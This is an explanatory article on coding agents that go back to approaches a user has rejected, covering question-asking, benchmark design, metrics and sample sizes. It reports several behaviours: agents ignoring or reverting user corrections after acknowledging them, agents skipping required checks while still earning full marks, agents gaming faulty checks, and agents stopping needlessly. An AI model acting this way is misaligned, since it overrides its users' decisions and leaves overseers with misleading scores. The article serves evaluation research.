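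The amount of attention a question takes also depends on its content. Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues tested this with simulated customer-service users in *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026). They consider a question valuable if the answer isn't already in the conversation, the agent can't look it up, the task requires it, and the user can supply it. Each question takes one unit of attention, plus up to one more if it is hard to read and up to one more if it is avoidable. Suppose a judge gave the request above 14 out of 20 for readability and 9 out of 10 for value. It would take 1 + 0.3 + 0.1 = 1.4 units. "Shall I continue?" is much shorter, but it might score 20 for readability and only 1 for value, and would then take 1 + 0 + 0.9 = 1.9 units.

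Zhang and colleagues limited agents to between one and three questions per task. This reduced the demand on users' attention by 36% to 73% and kept 86% to 94% of the task reward agents earned when they could ask freely. Checking each question against a memory of the user's earlier answers reduced the demand by another 13%. The newest models, GPT-6 Astra and Grok 4.6, gained more than twice as much reward per unit of attention as any of the other six, so results from earlier models may understate how well current agents ask questions.

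A limit on how many questions an agent can ask should exempt requests to reopen a rejected approach. In the customer-service tests, the harness refused questions beyond the limit, and the agent continued without an answer. A coding agent in that position might go ahead with the rejected retry helper. Zhang and colleagues made a similar exception for confirmations that a company's policy required.

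Before asking a question, an agent can also check whether the user's answer would make any difference. *CONTRA* (2026) describes a method that writes a program for each alternative answer, runs the programs, and keeps the question only if they behave differently. In tests with four coding agents, it chose the necessary questions more accurately than the methods it was compared with. For the intermittent test, an agent using this check would ask the user to choose between options A and B, but not what to call the new helper.

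Waiting too long to ask also causes problems. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) removed information from tasks and supplied it at fixed points during the run. The agents couldn't ask for it themselves, so the experiment measured only how useful an answer was at each point. The table shows the results for missing constraints on the coding benchmark SWE-Bench Pro. Success means that at least one of three attempts solved the task.

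| When the agent learned the constraint | Success rate |
|---|---|
| After 10% of the expected actions | 0.81 |
| After 30%, 50% or 70% | 0.74 |
| After 90% | 0.68 |
| Never | 0.56 |

The decline with time is uncertain because the test covered only 31 combinations of task and model, and the drop from 0.81 to 0.68 is a difference of four combinations. Even so, a late answer appears to be better than none. The same work recorded how often older models asked for missing information in 300 sessions of simulated office work. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23%, on average about halfway through, while Gemini 3 Flash never asked.

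The best time to ask about a rejection depends on the question. Right after step 5, the agent could have asked, "Does that also rule out checking repeatedly until the invoice is there?" The answer would have settled the scope of the rejection before the agent wrote any more code. Asking the user to allow waiting after all only makes sense later, when the agent can say what else has failed.

### Vendors' guidance

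The vendors' guidance largely leaves open when an agent should hand a decision back to the user. The February 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, a document on how its models should behave, includes a guideline to state assumptions and ask clarifying questions "when appropriate", according to thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. Anthropic's 2024 guide to building agents describes them as returning to a person for information or judgement, according to *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (2026).

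A reply in the Cursor forum thread *Endless loop correcting, never seeking user input* suggests a more specific rule. The agent should propose a hypothesis and wait for confirmation before it attempts a fix, and ask for guidance after three attempts. The reply also notes that some users want an agent to keep trying on its own, while others prefer to discuss each step. Waiting for confirmation each time would have prevented the return at step 19, but the user would have had to answer a question before every attempt. A user who wants fewer questions can require confirmation only for approaches on the rejection record.

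### When nobody is there to answer

Many people start an agent in the evening and read its report the next morning, so an agent that stops at 1 a.m. to ask a question may do no more work until then. *Knowing When to Stop* says little about this delay, because in the experiment with the monitor a script removed the fault as soon as the agent escalated.

*Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* describes a harness for robots that borrows ideas from coding agents. It has one tool that asks the user a question and waits for the answer, and another that sends a message without waiting. A coding agent can use both kinds of tool. It should wait for an answer before changing the invoice test, but it can send the request, continue with tasks that don't depend on the answer, and put the open question at the top of its report. The harness shouldn't treat an unanswered request as approval after a time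 limit, because a user who is asleep hasn't agreed to reconsider the rejected approach.

Users can avoid some of the delay by giving conditional permission before they leave. For the invoice test, the user might write, "If the worker has no signal and the lock doesn't help, you may wait up to five seconds in this test." The agent then only has to show that both conditions hold. The permission should name conditions someone can check in the record, because "wait if you really have to" would leave the decision with the agent.

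## Testing whether a remedy works

To test a remedy, a team has to make the alternatives fail after the user rejects an approach, so that the agent has a reason to return to it, and then compare runs with and without the remedy. None of the benchmarks described below does this, but a team can borrow parts from several of them.

### Building the tasks

The test needs tasks on which the agent's first approach is predictable. A team can run the agent ten times on each candidate task and keep the tasks where it takes the same approach at least eight times. *Benchmarking Language Model Creativity* (2024) automates part of this by having a model solve a problem and list the techniques in its solution, such as recursion or hash maps, then adding a ban on one of them to the problem. *CreativeBench* (2026) also uses constraints to block common solutions, and it requires the code to pass every test.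 A ban on recursion is narrower than most rejections of an approach, so a person should still write the rejections.

The team saves each session just after the agent's first attempt and adds a rejection with a reason. For the intermittent test, the user could write, "Do not fix this by waiting longer. The checkout page reads the invoice just as early, so a wait would hide the fault." The reason makes it easier to agree on a matching rule before the runs begin. The saved attempt should come from the model under test, because a model's own earlier text may affect what it does next.

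The alternatives to the rejected approach have to fail reliably. The original test fails only once in about twenty runs, so it would usually pass even with a useless lock. If the team makes the worker take three seconds every time, the test always fails with the lock or separate test data but still passes with the rejected five-second wait. The rejected approach must work, or the agent has little reason to return to it.

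Half of the tasks have one permitted solution and the other half have none. In the solvable version of the invoice task, the agent can change the worker so that it signals when it has finished. In the unsolvable version, the worker is another company's program, which sends no such signal and which the agent can't change, so the agent should ask the user. Both versions should look the same until the agent examines the worker. Someone should also try hard to solve the unsolvable tasks, since an agent may find a solution that their designer missed.

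A fixed script is safer than a language model for the user's replies. Kim and colleagues examined replays with four designs of simulated user, and one design let the agent continue where the real user had stepped in at least once in 96.1% of replays. In a test of whether an agent returns to a rejected approach, a simulated user that replied "fine, continue" could accidentally permit that approach again.

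The team should also check that the test can distinguish a good agent from a bad one. Kim and colleagues replayed 89 sessions with one agent instructed to repeat actions that the real user had objected to and another instructed to avoid them. They scored each agent on the share of goals met and the number of messages the user had to send. With their own simulated user, the agent that avoided those actions won 66.3% of comparisons, counting ties as half. With the three other simulated users, it won between 50.6% and 55.6%, which could be chance, so a test can miss even a difference created on purpose. The equivalent check for returns to rejected approaches is to tell one agent to go back to the rejected approach after two failures and another never to do so.

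### What to measure

| Measure | How to calculate it |
|---|---|
| Return rate | Runs with a return ÷ runs in which at least one alternative failed after the rejection |
| Steps before the return | Step of the return − step of the rejection |
| Permitted solutions found | Solvable runs that end with a working, permitted solution ÷ all solvable runs |
| Correct requests | Unsolvable runs in which the agent checks the permitted options and then asks the user, without a return ÷ all unsolvable runs |
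| Needless stops | Solvable runs in which the agent gives up or hands the problem back ÷ all solvable runs |

The return rate alone can be misleading, because an agent that always stops after its first failure gets a perfect score of zero. Each row of the next table shows invented results for 100 solvable and 100 unsolvable runs, all with at least one failed alternative.

| Agent | Return rate | Permitted solutions found | Correct requests | Needless stops |
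|---|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 20% | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Remedy A | 10% | 62% | 50% | 12% |
| Remedy B | 5% | 35% | 80% | 50% |
| Always stops after one failure | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |

Remedy B has half the return rate of remedy A, but with B the agent no longer finds 25 of the 60 solutions it found without any remedy. Most users would prefer A. The agent that always stops also gets a perfect score for correct requests if it checks the worker before asking, so the team needs the solvable tasks to identify it. *Knowing When to Stop* likewise separates giving up too early from continuing too long.

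The judge has to read the whole trajectory. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) describes an airline-booking run that received full marks for its final state even though the agent had skipped a required check after a cancellation. A score based on the final code would also miss an agent that writes the retry helper, deletes it and finishes with the signal. Counting attempted returns separately from those that reach the files also helps, because a check that blocks edits may keep every return out of the code without reducing the number of attempts.

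The average number of steps before an agent returns to a rejected approach includes only the runs in which it returns. If a remedy prevents every early return and has no effect on late ones, this average rises even though no return was delayed. Measuring the share of all runs with a return by steps 10, 20 and 40 avoids this problem.

If a remedy makes the agent ask for help before trying anything, those runs drop out of the return rate's denominator, so the team should also report returns as a share of all runs started. Alternatively, the team could start every run from a saved session in which two alternatives have already failed, so that every run includes a chance to return. This is cheaper but misses anything the remedy would have changed earlier in the session. The starting point can also affect the results. In *EvoCode-Bench* (2026), agents working on multi-round coding tasks often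 succeeded from a correctly completed earlier state but failed on the same instructions when they had to build on their own previous work.

### How many runs

Suppose the return rate is 20% without the remedy and the team wants to detect a fall to 10%. The usual standards are 80% power, meaning that the test would detect a real fall of this size four times in five, and a 5% significance level, meaning that it would report a difference one time in twenty if the remedy did nothing. With p₁ = 0.20, p₂ = 0.10 and their mean p̄ = 0.15, the number of runs in each arm (with and without the remedy) is:

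n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

n = [1.96 × √0.255 + 0.84 × √0.25]² / 0.01 ≈ 199

So the team needs about 200 runs per arm. With 50, it would detect the fall less than a third of the time. To detect a smaller fall, from 20% to 15%, it would need about 900. These figures count only runs in which an alternative failed. If that happens in 60% of runs, the team has to start about 333 per arm to get 200.

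Even 200 runs give only a rough check on whether the remedy does harm. Only half of them are solvable, and if the agent solves about 60% of those, the 95% margin of error on the difference between the arms is about 14 percentage points. A remedy could prevent one solution in ten without the test clearly showing it.

The formula also assumes that the runs are independent, but repeated runs of one task are not. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), a benchmark of business workflows, runs each task 20 times with a simulated user whose wording varies. This shows how dependable an agent is on that task, but all 20 runs have the same files, obstacles and tempting shortcut. If an agent always returned to the rejected approach on some tasks and never on others, every run of a task after the first would add no information.

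The loss of precision depends on ρ, the correlation between runs of the same task. If each task has m runs, n runs in one arm estimate its return rate about as precisely as n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent runs would. With 20 tasks, ten runs of each and ρ = 0.3, the 200 runs are equivalent to about 200 / 3.7 ≈ 54 independent runs.

Testing the same tasks with and without the remedy removes much of the noise caused by differences between tasks, because a task that often leads agents back to rejected approaches does so in both arms. But a remedy may work on some tasks and fail on others, and estimating how often it works requires more tasks. For the same number of runs, it is therefore better to run 100 tasks twice in each arm than 20 tasks ten times.

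The analysis should then compare the arms task by task. Kim and colleagues did this with a sign test, which counts the tasks each side won. In their 89 tasks, the agent that avoided the user's objections won 52, lost 23, and tied 14, a result that chance would produce about once in a thousand tests. With only 20 tasks and no ties, the remedy would have to win at least 15 to reach the 5% significance level.

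### Existing benchmarks with simulated users

Most of these benchmarks test whether an agent can obtain or follow information from a user. *Dialogue-SWEBench* (King and Flanigan, 2026) removes important details from the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified and lets agents ask a simulated user for them. On a sample of 50 problems, the paper's agent with GPT-5-mini solved 68% when the user replied and 40% when the user was unavailable after the opening message. One of the paper's examples happens to include a rejection. The agent proposed converting any input into a set, and the user said the code should raise an error instead. The user's alternative worked, so the agent didn't have to find one itself.

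Tests based on recorded sessions can include rejections made by real users. *SWE-Together* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) has 109 tasks built from such sessions. A simulated user follows the original user's intentions and can redirect an agent that is on the wrong path. The study measures how much correction each agent needs, but it doesn't separate returns to a rejected approach from other mistakes.

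In other benchmarks, simulated users change or defend a technical choice. *SWE-DIVE* (Brehme, Steenhoek and Breu, 2026) tested a "Mind Changer", who in one example switched implementation strategies during the session. Its pilot covered 11 tasks. In *SWE-Touch* (2026), the user edits the code and later insists that the agent stop reverting the edit. This role is called "Miscalibrated Builder", which suggests that the user's code may be wrong and that the agent has a reason to disobey.

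The study closest to testing remedies is *TellOnce* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026). It used 19 tasks from one developer's past sessions and checked whether agents followed 29 preferences the developer had expressed in corrections, such as cleaning up temporary files. Across six models, agents followed 31.6% of the preferences without any reminder, 55.0% with all the rules in the context, and 70.1% when the harness also checked explicit criteria while the agent worked. An earlier version of the paper, *Getting Better at Working With You*, called the method TRACE.

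These figures measure the gap between having a rule available and following it. Zhou and colleagues also noticed agents that acknowledged a correction or repeated it in their plan and then ignored it, but they don't report how often this happened. The 15-point gain from checking is about four of the 29 preferences, all from one person, so its size is uncertain. In a later experiment outside coding, Zhou and colleagues hid the remedy's stored rules and check results from the judge that scored violations. A test of whether agents return to rejected approaches should do the same, because otherwise an agent could score well by satisfying a faulty check.

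| Benchmark or study | Main result it reports | Does it build in a rejection? | Does it make alternatives fail afterwards? |
|---|---|---|---|
| King and Flanigan | Problems solved | No, only by chance | No |
| Wu and colleagues | Goals met and corrections needed | Only if the original user rejected something | No, though they may fail |
| Kim and colleagues | Goals met, adjusted for the user's messages | Users objected to an action in every session, but not always to an approach | No, though they may fail |
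| Brehme and colleagues | Problems solved, broken tests and wasted work | The user may switch strategy | No |
| Zhou and colleagues | Preferences followed | Corrections from earlier sessions | No |

*CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for customer accounts, has a scoring rule worth copying. In one task, a business rule blocks a $1,000 transfer and the user then asks for $50. The agent has to complete the $50 transfer, and it fails if it executes the $1,000 transfer at any point in the run. The task differs from the coding problem because the rejection comes from a business rule rather than the user, and the user's next request works immediately.

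### Checking a team's own sessions

A team can calculate the same return rate from its own logs if it keeps complete trajectories, including sessions that developers abandoned. It can find possible rejections by searching for messages such as "don't do it that way", declined edits and undone changes. A model can then look for places where the agent later returned to a rejected approach, and people can confirm the matches.

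*TraceDance* (2026), a system that turns real agent traces into tests, similarly applies a text rule and then a model. In one example, the rule flagged a retry because it didn't detect a setting that was already in the command. The model found that the case was genuine anyway, because the agent had ignored all three fixes suggested in the error message. A text search is useful for finding candidate cases but shouldn't decide which ones are genuine.

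The instructions Tang and colleagues gave their model are a good starting point for the second stage. The researchers asked for quotations, told the model to keep episodes with different violated constraints separate, and allowed it to give an empty list. A search for returns to rejected approaches needs quotations or diffs that show the rejection, the failed alternative and the later match. It should also include returns that the developer never noticed.

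To test a remedy on live work, the team should switch it on at random, as Meta did with half its traffic in the Wink trial. Comparing last month with this month would also pick up the effects of model updates and changes in the work. A randomized test needs many sessions. If 5% of sessions contain a chance to return to a rejected approach, as in the earlier invented example, each arm needs 4,000 sessions to yield 200 chances.

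A smaller team can cut old sessions at the point where the alternatives had failed and run the agent from there. It has to let the agent continue for a while, because the first action may not show whether the agent will repeat the mistake. When *TraceDance* cut the session with the ignored fixes and asked two models for their next action, Kimi K3 adopted one of the suggested fixes. Claude Opus 4.8 only checked which packages were available, so it could still have repeated the mistake afterwards.

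Testing a remedy only on sessions where the agent returned to a rejected approach can make the remedy look effective when it isn't. Suppose an agent returns in 20% of runs, at random, and the team picks 50 sessions that contained a return. If the team reruns them with a useless remedy, about 10 will contain a return, and the rate will seem to have fallen from 100% to 20%. Rerunning the same sessions without the remedy would also give about 10 returns, so the comparison needs to include those reruns.

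Logs also leave out some of the worst cases. Wu and colleagues could turn only 0.97% of 11,260 sessions into tasks, partly because they needed public code and results they could check locally. They also removed sessions in which the human had written most of the final change. That filter is sensible for a benchmark of agents, but it would also remove developers who take over after the agent returns to a rejected approach a second time. Kim and colleagues point out that published sessions come only from developers who chose to share them, and that the sessions in SWE-chat come mostly from early adopters working on open-source code.

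The remedy may also change the developers' behavior. If recording a rejection takes one click, they may record minor objections that they would otherwise have kept to themselves. If agents follow these more easily, the return rate would fall even if the agent treated serious rejections as before. The team can check for this by comparing the number of rejections in each arm and by reporting returns per session alongside the return rate.
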